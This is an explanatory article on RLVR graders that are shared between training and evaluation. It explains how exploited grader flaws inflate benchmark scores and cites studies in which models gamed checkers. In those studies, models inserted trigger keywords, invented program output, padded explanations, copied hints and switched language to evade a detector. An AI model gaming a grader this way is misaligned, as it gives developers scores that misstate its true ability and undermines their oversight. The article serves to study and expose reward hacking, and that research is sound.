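# Using the same grader to train and evaluate reasoning models, and how it hides reward exploitation

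## What is a grader, and why does the same one often train a model and score it?

A grader, also called a verifier, checker or scorer, is an automatic procedure that decides whether a language model's response counts as correct. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, and their developers use graders both to train and to evaluate them. During training, the grader's verdicts are the reward, and the training method adjusts the model to earn more reward. After training, a grader marks the model's answers to a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, and the share marked correct becomes the published score.

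The training grader supplies the reward, and the evaluation grader produces the published score. They are often the same program. This is a problem because graders make mistakes, and a model that trains for long enough against a faulty grader can learn to give wrong answers that the grader accepts. When the same grader then marks the benchmark, those wrong answers raise the published score.

### One problem, from training to benchmark

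A maths problem might ask how many different codes a four-digit combination lock can take, and the answer key lists 10,000. In training, the model (called the policy in reinforcement learning) writes several responses to the problem, perhaps eight. Each may be hundreds of words long, but the grader needs only the few characters that give the final answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of maths graders, divides grading into steps. The program extracts the final answer from the text, normalises it by tidying up the notation, and compares it with the key under some rule of equivalence. The response earns a reward only if the two match.

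This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open language models. Earlier methods took the reward from a second neural network that estimated how much people would like a response. RLVR replaces that network with a function that checks the response.

Many RLVR projects then use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the rewards of the other responses to the same problem. If the grader accepts two of the eight lock responses and gives each a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts that average from every reward and divides by the standard deviation, so an accepted response ends up at about +1.7 and a rejected one at about −0.6. The update makes text like the accepted responses more likely and text like the rejected ones less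 likely. If the grader accepts all eight, or none, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The calculation uses the grader's rewards and has no separate check of whether an answer was right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, concludes that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

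After training, the developers test the model on held-out problems, which they have reserved for evaluation. One asks how many codes are possible on a five-digit lock, and the correct answer is 100,000. A grader extracts the model's answer, normalises it and compares it with the correct one. The result now counts toward a percentage score instead of being used to update the model. Since the computation is the same as in training, it makes sense for developers to reuse the function they have already written.

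A false positive is a wrong response that the grader accepts. One of the four graders in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal when they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 as the answer to the four-digit problem and 100,001 as the answer to the five-digit one. Xin also found false negatives, which are correct responses that the grader rejects. Some graders accept an expression but reject the same expression with a full stop after it.

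Random false positives mostly slow training down, though Gupta and Joshi report that they can also lower the accuracy a model finally reaches. An exploitable false positive, one that the policy can trigger often enough for the updates to reinforce it, is more dangerous because it can stop real improvement or make the model's true accuracy collapse. The rounding flaw seems unlikely to be exploitable in this way, since a model that can get within one of 10,000 can usually get to 10,000. Other flaws are much easier to trigger. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language models acting as graders approved a response consisting of a single colon.

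### Answer checkers, test suites and judge models

The lock problem needs an answer checker, which compares a final answer with a key. For code, the usual grader is a test suite, which runs the model's program on prepared inputs and accepts it if every output is as expected. A judge model is a language model that reads the response and grades it. Often it has a reference answer and must reply yes or no. For open-ended work such as medical advice or essays, it may have only a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet.

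These graders tend to err in different directions. Answer checkers mostly reject correct answers in unfamiliar notation, while judge models lean towards accepting wrong ones. Test suites accept wrong programs when no test exercises the fault. Gupta and Joshi caution that these are tendencies, and that the direction of error depends more on what a grader checks and who built it than on its type. The word "correct" therefore needs a qualifier when it describes many of a model's outputs together. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, treat correctness as relative to a particular version of a particular grader, and ask anyone who reports it to state how the answer was extracted and how the grader is known to fail.

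### Degrees of sharing

A shared grader, in the sense that matters for exploitation, is either one grader used for both training and evaluation or two graders with the same flaws. Sharing is a matter of degree, since two graders can have some flaws in common but not others.

At one extreme, training and evaluation use identical grader code. Any false positive that training has reinforced will then count as a success at evaluation, provided the benchmark gives the model a chance to exploit it.

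In a looser case, training and evaluation use the same library with different settings. Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source answer checker, can look for answers in LaTeX (the typesetting language of mathematics) or in plain notation, and Xin found that these two settings disagreed on about half of the answer pairs in the audit. Naming Math-Verify without its settings therefore doesn't fully identify a paper's grader. A flaw in how the library compares answers could remain when the settings change, but a flaw in how one setting finds the answer might not.

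The problem is hardest to notice when separate graders make the same mistakes. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models with Hugging Face's checker and adapted their benchmark script from the Qwen2.5-Math project, which has its own checker. Different teams wrote the two checkers, but they performed very similarly when Huang and colleagues ran both on the same responses. They also note that hand-written rules in general struggle to recognize equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Checkers with similar rules can easily fail on the same responses, although similar error rates don't prove that they do.

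The evidence of overlap is more direct for judge models. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the errors of nine leading judge models coincided so often that polling all nine was worth about as much as polling two independent judges. Using different judge models for training and evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the two graders have different flaws.

### Documented cases

*Tulu 3* is a clear example because it describes both uses in enough detail to compare them. Models often ignored the answer format requested for MATH, a collection of competition problems, so the team wrote evaluation code that tries three ways of finding the answer. The reported MATH score comes from this "flex" scheme. The training reward follows the same logic, so the reward function came from the developers' own benchmark code.

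The other two training tasks are similar, though the report is less explicit about whether training and evaluation share code. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, both the reward and the benchmark score are based on comparing the last number in the response with the answer key. For instruction following, the training prompts include constraints from the taxonomy behind the IFEval benchmark, and each constraint template has a function that checks the response. The team also used benchmark scores to choose its final 8-billion-parameter model, looking for the checkpoint with the best overall performance on MATH and IFEval. Closely related graders were therefore used to train the model, select the version to release and produce the published scores. The gains from this stage were modest, with MATH rising from 42.0 to 43.7 at that size, and shared grading alone does not show that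 any of the rise was false.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to rank their own answers by confidence. It gives a single list of graders for computing rewards during training and assessing correctness during evaluation: exact text matching, Math-Verify, a judge model and code tests. The two training sets needed only exact matching and Math-Verify, so the actual overlap is narrower than the list suggests. Math-Verify rewarded answers to 15,000 maths training problems, then scored the models on GSM8K, a 500-problem subset of MATH and 1,000 held-out problems from the training source.

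Luo and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the grader by re-grading four question-answering benchmarks with two more judge models. Their method stayed ahead of ordinary RLVR, although its lead on their main measure shrank from 0.05 to 0.02. But a judge model had scored those benchmarks from the start, and no judge model had supplied the training reward, so the check did not cover the scores produced by the same grader used in training.

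Other papers treat the overlap as a problem. *SWIM* (2026), on generating essays that imitate students of a given ability, derives its reward from the same automatic essay scorer it uses for evaluation, and says that the improvement may reflect adaptation to that scorer. The team re-scored part of its output with two scorers not used in the reward, and both also showed an improvement. Graders used this way are reference graders, which researchers treat as closer to the truth than the training grader without assuming that they are infallible. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) goes further and rejects the training grader's score as evidence, because its rubric is the "referee during training" and the score is therefore bound to rise. The paper instead uses two judge models from different families to check whether the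 answers improved.

Nobody appears to have counted how often the same grader is used for both training and evaluation. Xin presents this double role as normal in maths. Huang and colleagues describe rule-based checkers as dominant in training and say that relying on them for evaluation is common in most earlier work. These remarks establish that the same type of grader usually does both jobs, but not how often it is the same code. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes graders of robot behaviour that also serve both purposes. A proper count would require papers to identify their evaluation grader separately from their training grader, as Gupta and Joshi's proposed reporting checklist asks them to do.

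### Why teams share graders

The need to save compute helps explain why developers use a fast, simple grader in training, but it is a much weaker reason to use the same one for evaluation. In the maths training run of Luo and colleagues, the model wrote 32 responses to each problem over half a pass through 15,000 problems, which required about 240,000 gradings. A rule-based checker is very attractive at that volume. Huang and colleagues did use judge models in training, but limited them to at most 7 billion parameters because larger ones would be impractical. The three maths benchmarks in the Luo study needed fewer than 3,000 gradings for each model, few enough to use a slower and more careful grader.

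Convenience is a bigger reason for sharing a grader, because current tools package training and evaluation together. Prime Intellect, which publishes the Verifiers software library, defines an "environment" as a bundle of task inputs, the machinery that runs the model, and a reward function or rubric. It offers this bundle for both training and evaluation. A developer who uses one environment for both gets a shared grader by default and has to do extra work to avoid it.

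The most respectable motive for using the same grader is comparability. A score means little unless other models were graded the same way, and the details of grading can matter a great deal. The Tülu team found that its flexible method of extracting answers sometimes raised reported MATH scores by up to 10 points over a stricter format. Together AI says that the local sandbox it used to train its code-writing model, DeepCoder, follows "identical evaluation code" from the public repository of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, so that results stay consistent with existing leaderboards. Comparability is a sensible reason to evaluate with the standard grader, but it doesn't justify training on that grader or reporting its score alone.

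### How this differs from contamination

The best-known reason benchmarks can be unreliable is data contamination, in which test problems leak into the training data. A contaminated model can recite an answer it has seen. Gupta and Joshi cite a test that gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, the 500-problem subset of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

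The standard remedy is to write or collect new problems. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) was built to do this. But new problems don't fix flaws in a shared grader. Even if the five-digit lock problem has never appeared in anyone's training data, a grader with the rounding flaw will still accept 100,001. Similarly, if a model trains against LiveCodeBench's evaluation code and is then tested on new LiveCodeBench problems, the same code still scores its answers. Each coding problem has its own tests, so a gap in one set may not recur in the next, but faults in the shared evaluation code, such as in the way it compares outputs, would recur.

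A new benchmark can also change the grader, sometimes as a side effect. The Tülu team removed overlapping training data and held back a suite of unseen tasks. These included a new instruction-following test with 52 constraints, compared with IFEval's 25, which the team wrote to distinguish general skill from overfitting to the old constraints. New constraints need new checking functions, so the test changes both the questions and the grader. If a model scored lower on such a test, we couldn't tell from the score which change was responsible.

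Nor does changing the grader detect contamination. A memorised answer is usually a correct one, and a perfect grader would accept it.

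## How does a shared grader turn an exploited flaw into a measured gain?

A benchmark score is the share of responses that the grader accepts, and some of the responses it accepts are wrong. Let p be the model's true accuracy, the share of its responses that are in fact correct. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and let b be the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. The measured score m is then:

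m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The term p(1 − b) is the share of responses that are correct and pass, and (1 − p)a is the share that are wrong and pass. This holds for any grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Both a and b are averages over the responses that a particular model writes, so they can change when the model changes, even if the grader's code stays the same.

### An invented example

Suppose a model starts with a true accuracy of 50%. The grader accepts 2% of its wrong responses and rejects 10% of its correct ones, mostly over formatting. Training raises true accuracy to 52%. The model has also found a flaw in the grader, which now accepts 20% of its wrong responses, and it has learned the expected format, so the grader rejects only 2% of its correct ones. For every 1,000 responses, the counts are:

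| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 500 | 520 |
| Correct and accepted | 450 | 510 |
| Wrong and accepted | 10 | 96 |
| Measured score | 46.0% | 60.6% |

The measured gain is 14.6 points, but the true gain is 2 points. About 2% of the responses the grader accepted were wrong before training, and about 16% were wrong afterwards.

Changing p, a and b one at a time shows where the 14.6 points come from. The extra correct answers account for 1.8 points, the extra wrong answers that the grader accepts for 8.6, and the drop in rejected correct answers for 4.2. (Making the changes in a different order shifts each figure by less than half a point.)

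The 4.2 points are an awkward case because the model did not cheat to gain them. It learned to write its answers in a format the grader can parse. Gupta and Joshi report that some policies similarly learned to add the \boxed{} marker that Math-Verify searches for. A developer may well want this change, but the model is no better at the underlying problems, and a grader that could parse both the old and new formats would not have shown this part of the gain.

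Now suppose a second grader marks the same responses, and its error rates stay at 2% and 10% throughout. It would report 46.0% before training and 47.8% after, a gain of 1.8 points. When error rates stay constant, the measured gain equals the true gain multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.88 here, so this grader slightly understates the true gain. The inflated gain in the example therefore comes from the change in the error rates. Even quite high error rates would not inflate the gain if they stayed constant. This assumes the second grader lacks the flaw that the model exploited. If it had the same flaw, its false-positive rate would rise too, and it would report the same 14.6-point gain.

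Readers can't detect the problem from the score alone. Someone who saw 60.6% and assumed that the original error rates still applied would calculate a true accuracy of about 67%, when it is actually 52%.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Whether training raises the false-positive rate depends on the kind of errors the grader makes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on other features of the problem or response, such as a keyword or a style of notation.

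A policy cannot learn to trigger a coin flip. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. On average, a correct response earns a reward of 1 − b and a wrong response earns a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

which statisticians call Youden's index, after a 1950 paper on rating diagnostic tests. A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often has J = 0, and a negative J means that it favours wrong ones.

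After GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, a correct response has an expected reward of (1 − p)J and a wrong one has −pJ. At the start of the invented example, these are +0.44 and −0.44, whereas a perfect grader would give +0.5 and −0.5. The signal is 12% weaker but still favours correct answers. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales both numbers by the same factor without changing their signs.

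The theory therefore predicts that, as long as J is above zero, random errors affect how fast the policy learns but not what it eventually learns. In an earlier version of the paper, Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. At J = 0 the policy drifts, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against its unit tests, flipped some of the verdicts at random, and used the result as the reward. They then evaluated the models with the original tests without flipping any verdicts, so the training and evaluation graders differed. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The last column below, calculated from the score identity, gives the gain that the noisy training grader would have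 measured had it also done the evaluation.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training | True gain (points) | Gain by the noisy grader (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 | +4.1 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
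| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 | +1.3 |

With J above zero, the noisy grader would have shown smaller gains than the real ones. Its scores would still have been badly wrong in absolute terms (about 74% for the model that solved 14.6%), but it would not have shown progress where there was none. The exception is the bottom row, where the model lost almost all of its ability and the grader that caused the loss would have shown a small improvement.

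The experiment supports the claim about the direction of learning better than the claim about where learning ends up. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, and the noisier ones finished lower. They might have caught up with more training, but the results don't show that. Some models are also more sensitive to noise than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

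### Systematic errors can be learned

The calculation changes when the grader's error depends on the response. If a grader accepts anything containing a certain phrase, its false-positive rate is the share of the model's wrong responses that contain the phrase, and the model controls that share. In the invented example, if a rose from 0.02 to 0.20, the phrase would have gone from appearing in one in 50 wrong responses to one in five.

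GRPO can produce that rise without any intent to deceive. Suppose the policy writes eight wrong responses to a hard problem, and one happens to include the phrase. The grader accepts only that response. After GRPO normalises the rewards, the accepted response has an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. The update makes the phrase a little more likely, and the group contains no correct response to counteract this. As the phrase appears more often, it earns more rewards, and further updates reinforce it. Once it appears in all eight responses, the policy stops learning from the problem, whether or not it can solve it.

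J is little help in predicting this because it can be close to 1 at the start, when the phrase is rare, and fall as the policy learns to use the phrase. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has yet extended the theory to exploitable errors under GRPO-style updates, so the best evidence comes from experiments.

### Planting flaws on purpose

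Egashira and colleagues chose a task where they could always compute the right answer, adding and subtracting long decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect grader and introduced one flaw at a time. Their main runs trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each run lasted 500 steps and covered 32,000 distinct problems. They then tested both models on 500 new problems, sampling 16 responses to each and marking them with the perfect grader.

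| Error in the training grader | Qwen true accuracy | OLMo true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

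Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2% at the sampling temperature used in training. Less random sampling alone raised the untrained Qwen's score to 53.3%, so part of the improvement under the clean grader came from greater consistency. A grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did limited damage to Qwen, but one that accepted any answer mentioning "python" destroyed its ability to add.

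The two keywords had such different effects because they came with different habits. Under the "Certainly" flaw, the model opened with that word and then usually solved the problem properly. The reward no longer depended on getting the sum right, so accuracy levelled off early. Under the "python" flaw, the model wrote a short program and made up its output because it couldn't run code. For the sum above, it reported −33.054 instead of 79.637. The grader rewarded these responses anyway, and the model lost the working method it had before.

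Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would get from a perfect grader. They planted dozens of three-word triggers, one per training run. The phrase "to the result" appeared in 12.1% of initial responses and tended to accompany correct work, and true accuracy levelled off at 68%. The phrase "reason step by" was about as common but tended to accompany wrong answers. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat its instructions repeatedly, and true accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" also tended to accompany wrong answers but appeared in only 5.9% of initial responses. The model stopped using the phrase, and true accuracy reached 89%.

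A flaw also has to produce reward reliably for the policy to exploit it. When the "python" rule fired only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training looked almost normal. This is probably because a response with the trigger then received an average reward of 0.5, which is less than an honest attempt receives once the model solves more than half of the problems. When the rule fired 80% of the time, the Qwen model began to collapse, then started to recover after about 100 steps.

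The same grader flaw can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw had no effect on it. The definition of an exploitable false positive therefore refers to the policy as well as the grader.

A lower grader error rate at the start of training did not guarantee a better result. Egashira and colleagues took a grader that accepted approximate answers and changed it to accept errors on only one side of the correct value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the trained models ended up worse, apparently because the reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

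Models also learned to avoid false negatives. In one run, the grader rejected every response written in English, right or wrong. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo confused the language detector by filling its responses with repeated English words. Both models then learned to add. In the score identity, b started near 1 and fell quickly, so the training grader's score would have risen much faster than true accuracy.

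These are artificial flaws in a simple task, and real graders can have several faults that interact. But results were similar across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. The results are good evidence that the reward alone can lead a policy to find and amplify a flaw.

### Why new problems do not expose the flaw

An exploit can carry over to held-out problems, as with the rounding flaw and the five-digit lock. This happens most easily when the exploit depends on the form of the response, such as a keyword or an opening line. In that case, the grader's false-positive rate is as high on the new problems as it was in training.

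The arithmetic experiments show this, because every training problem was new to the model when it appeared. The false-positive rate still climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50 under the rule that accepted approximate answers. After that, the flawed grader would have given the model close to full marks on any new set of similar problems.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, report an even wider gap on test prompts. Their task was to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules. A response was correct only if every digit was right, but the grader checked just the last two. Each prompt also included a hint in which only those two digits were right, so a response could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses to the test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Since this grader never rejects a correct response, the score identity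 gives a false-positive rate of about 99%. The set-up made exploitation unusually easy, because the prompts supplied the hint and the researchers had first fine-tuned the small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were exploits. The experiment therefore shows how completely a held-out score can fail, but provides little evidence of how often that happens.

Collecting more data from the same grader would not have helped. Moya and colleagues prove this for graders that accept every correct response by comparing two cases, one in which every accepted response is correct and another in which some are wrong. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, so the rewards, updates and training logs follow the same pattern. An alarm that relied on those logs alone would go off equally often in both cases. Somebody who reads the responses and spots a wrong answer can tell the cases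 apart, but only by using knowledge that the grader did not supply. The experiment supports this, since accuracy on the test prompts reached 95.2% when the researchers supplied true correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted responses and adjusted the training to use them.

A model can learn to exploit a grader without having seen an exploit beforehand. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. The model had to cite the features behind each decision, such as the user's role or the tool involved, and an exact checker could compute the true reasons. The training grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra, irrelevant features did not lower the reward, and the model learned to pad its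 explanations with them. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered.

The final test used 96 cases from four access-control programs not used in training. The flawed grader gave the explanations an average of 0.940, while their exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact score reached 0.871. The identity does not apply directly because these are graded scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts. Still, padding worked on unfamiliar programs as it had in training. The harm recurred in all ten replication runs and was statistically clear in seven, but its size varied too much to predict.

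Training may also favour flaws that carry over to new problems. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications with a grader that accepted one wrong answer to each. They kept the number of grader errors constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. GRPO reduced the proportion of wrong answers among rewarded responses by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, but increased it by 66 points when one wrong answer worked on all 64.

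The pattern arises because all the problems train the same weights. Each problem where the grader accepts a wrong answer makes the network more likely to give that answer on every problem, and each problem where the grader rejects it makes the network less likely to do so. If an answer passes on only one problem, training on the other 63 counteracts the increase, but nothing counteracts it if the answer always passes. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the pattern disappeared.

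The network had only about 100,000 weights, far fewer than a language model, and even the isolated errors grew when the training steps were large enough. But if the pattern holds at scale, training most amplifies the flaws that work on every problem, and those flaws will still work on a fresh set of problems. Held-out problems are a better check on flaws tied to a single task, such as the gaps in individual code test suites that *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines.

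## Why do maths answer checkers disagree about the same answer?

A maths answer checker extracts the answer from a response, normalizes it and compares it with the answer key. Two checkers can follow different rules at any of these steps, and a wrong choice at one step usually causes an error at the next. Because these rules are general, flaws in them are the most likely to persist when the problems change.

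### Finding the final answer

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for graders, expresses the verdict as V(H(Q, R), A), where Q is the question, R is the response and A is the answer key. H selects what to judge, such as the contents of the last \boxed{} in the response, and V judges it against the key. What counts as the final answer is partly a convention. For example, VerifyBench's human annotators marked a response wrong if it derived the right result but then stated a different one.

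The choice of extraction rule can change a score a lot. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-8B once on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and scored the saved responses with three extraction rules.

| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Take the number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
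| Look for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign | 720 | 54.59% |

The third rule did badly because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. Given "the answer is 6 × 3 = 18", a rule like this might return 6. The last-number rule can also pick the wrong number. It would return 15 from a response that ends "18 apples, or 3 more than Tom's 15". It gave the highest score here, but Verma does not treat that as proof that it is the right rule.

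Extraction also fails when the response is cut off too early. With a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), 59.2% of the same model's responses were cut off, and it scored 51.55%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% were cut off, and it scored 93.18%.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that MATH scores shifted by up to 10 points depending on how answers were extracted. That is about six times the MATH gain its 8-billion-parameter model made from RLVR.

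According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* looks for an answer by trying search patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the program starts with the last match, and it returns the first one it can convert into a mathematical expression. This lets it handle different formats, but it can also skip a final answer it cannot convert and return an earlier expression instead.

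### Deciding whether two answers are equal

The simplest comparison is a string match, which accepts only identical text and rejects 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. Normalisation removes some differences in how answers are written by deleting spaces, standardising LaTeX commands or dropping units. It can also remove differences that matter. Math-Verify turns "10 cm" into 10, and a checker that does the same to "10 m" will treat the two lengths as equal.

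A numeric comparison converts both answers to decimals and treats them as equal if they are close enough. A symbolic comparison uses computer algebra to subtract one answer from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. It can match (x + 1)² to x² + 2x + 1, which a string match cannot.

Suppose the answer key says 1/3 and the model answers 0.333333. A string match rejects the answer, and so does an exact symbolic comparison, because the two values differ by one three-millionth. A numeric comparison with a small tolerance accepts it. The right verdict depends on whether the problem asked for an exact value, which none of the three methods checks.

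### Testing checkers with answers known to be correct

In September 2026, Xin published an audit that measured these disagreements without human labels. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from maths datasets, and rewrote them using 43 rules. Some rewrites could not change the meaning, such as adding a full stop after a fraction, so a checker that rejected one had certainly produced a false negative. Others changed the meaning, such as adding 1 to a whole number, so a checker that accepted one had produced a false positive. Xin reported a third group separately, including boxed answers and answers with units, because checkers differ in whether they are supposed to handle them.

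The audit ran four checkers and collected 307,420 verdicts. The acceptance rates below cover only rewrites that preserve meaning and that Xin judged to be within each checker's scope.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Share of failures due to whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math family | 95.2% | 50.3% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 17.5% |
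| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-notation extraction | 53.8% | 74.1% |

The cascade's 12.7% failure rate came entirely from inputs on which it crashed or gave no verdict. It accepted every equivalent answer that it judged. The other three checkers always gave a verdict, and their failures were rejections of equivalent answers. A training program may give zero reward in both cases, but a developer would need to fix the two kinds of failure differently.

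Whitespace and punctuation differences account for so many of Math-Verify's failures partly because they make up about half the test, or 15,704 of the 31,266 equivalent pairs. Under LaTeX extraction, Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of these pairs, close to the 37.5% it rejected among the 634 pairs with rewritten sets. But it made almost no errors on several forms that look harder, including unreduced fractions, so it does have trouble with full stops and line breaks.

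The audit's counts imply that a little under half of the disagreements between the two Math-Verify settings (49.9% of all pairs) involved forms that Xin considered outside the plain-notation setting's scope. Xin also tested the two extraction methods separately, whereas Hugging Face describes using both together as the default. A team that keeps that default might see fewer rejections than Xin found with either setting.

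The string normalizer and the cascade disagreed on only 0.4% of the equivalent pairs that both judged, but those pairs contain only correct answers. On wrong answers that were off by one, the string normalizer rejected every example, while the cascade accepted some. High agreement on correct answers therefore doesn't show that two checkers have the same exploitable flaws.

The acceptance rates also depend on the mix of answers. Without the synthetic ones, the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the string normalizer. Xin trained no models and graded no model responses. Real models do not produce these rewrites equally often, so a checker that rejects 20% of them won't necessarily lower a benchmark score by 20 points.

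Studies of real responses, however, do find that checkers reject many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were actually correct, and most often had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. In another study they cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of rejected responses and the second is a share of correct ones. Huang and colleagues also found that rule-based maths checkers reject many correct answers but seldom accept wrong ones.

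### How 10,001 becomes equal to 10,000

The cascade accepts some off-by-one answers because it has the rounding flaw from the lock problem. In simplified form, its numeric step accepts an answer x for a key k when

|x − k| ≤ 0.0001 × |k|

If the key is 1,000, the permitted error is 0.1, so the checker rejects 1,001. If the key is 10,000, the permitted error is 1, so it accepts 10,001. If the key is 1,000,000, the permitted error is 100, so it accepts 200 wrong whole numbers.

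Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose correct answer was larger. The overall false-positive rate of 16.0% therefore mainly reflects how many large numbers were in the test. This flaw would not appear on AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

The tolerance exists so that rounded decimals such as 0.33333 match 1/3. A checker could still accept them and avoid the flaw by requiring exact equality whenever the key is a whole number.

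### Re-grading 3,751 models

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, shows how checker errors can affect published results. It included MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult competition problems. The original checker expected each response to end with a fixed sentence beginning "Final answer is". The prompt included five worked examples in this format, but many models did not follow it.

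Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes errors at all three steps. When extracting answers, the old checker found none in "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars". When converting text into mathematics, it failed to parse "100%" and reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0. When comparing answers, it treated 1/3 as different from 0.333333, and k = 1 as different from 1.

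In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the checker with Math-Verify and re-graded all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard. The average MATH-Hard score rose by 4.66 points, or about 61 problems, but the gains varied widely. DeepSeek models almost tripled their scores because the old checker could not parse the boxed answers they usually gave. Qwen models more than doubled theirs, and some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra subsets.

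This uneven effect reshuffled the top 20 on MATH-Hard and put Nvidia's AceMath models in the lead. The top four in the overall ranking, which included other benchmarks, stayed the same, but some models climbed 200 places or more. The old ranking had partly measured whether a model ended its responses with the required sentence. A developer who used the old checker as a training reward could have taught a model that sentence and moved it up the ranking without improving its maths.

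The higher scores don't prove that Math-Verify was right every time. Hugging Face gives examples of correct answers that the old checker missed, but no false-positive rate for the new one. A post by burtenshaw on the Hugging Face site described the leaderboard as retired in March 2025, a month after the re-grading, and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists it as an archived project.

### Which of these flaws could a policy exploit?

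Most of the errors described so far are false negatives, which can inflate a gain when the policy learns to avoid them, as in the invented example. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) measures this effect by scoring the same saved responses to 4,499 MATH problems in two ways. The strict score accepts only boxed answers. The flexible score also accepts final answers found in unboxed responses that did not reach the length limit.

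The untrained model did not box an answer on 668 of the problems. Those problems contributed 2.75 points to the trained model's gain under strict scoring, but only 1.49 under flexible scoring. The other 3,831 problems contributed −0.24 points under both. The total gain therefore falls from about 2.5 points to about 1.3 when the checker does not require a box.

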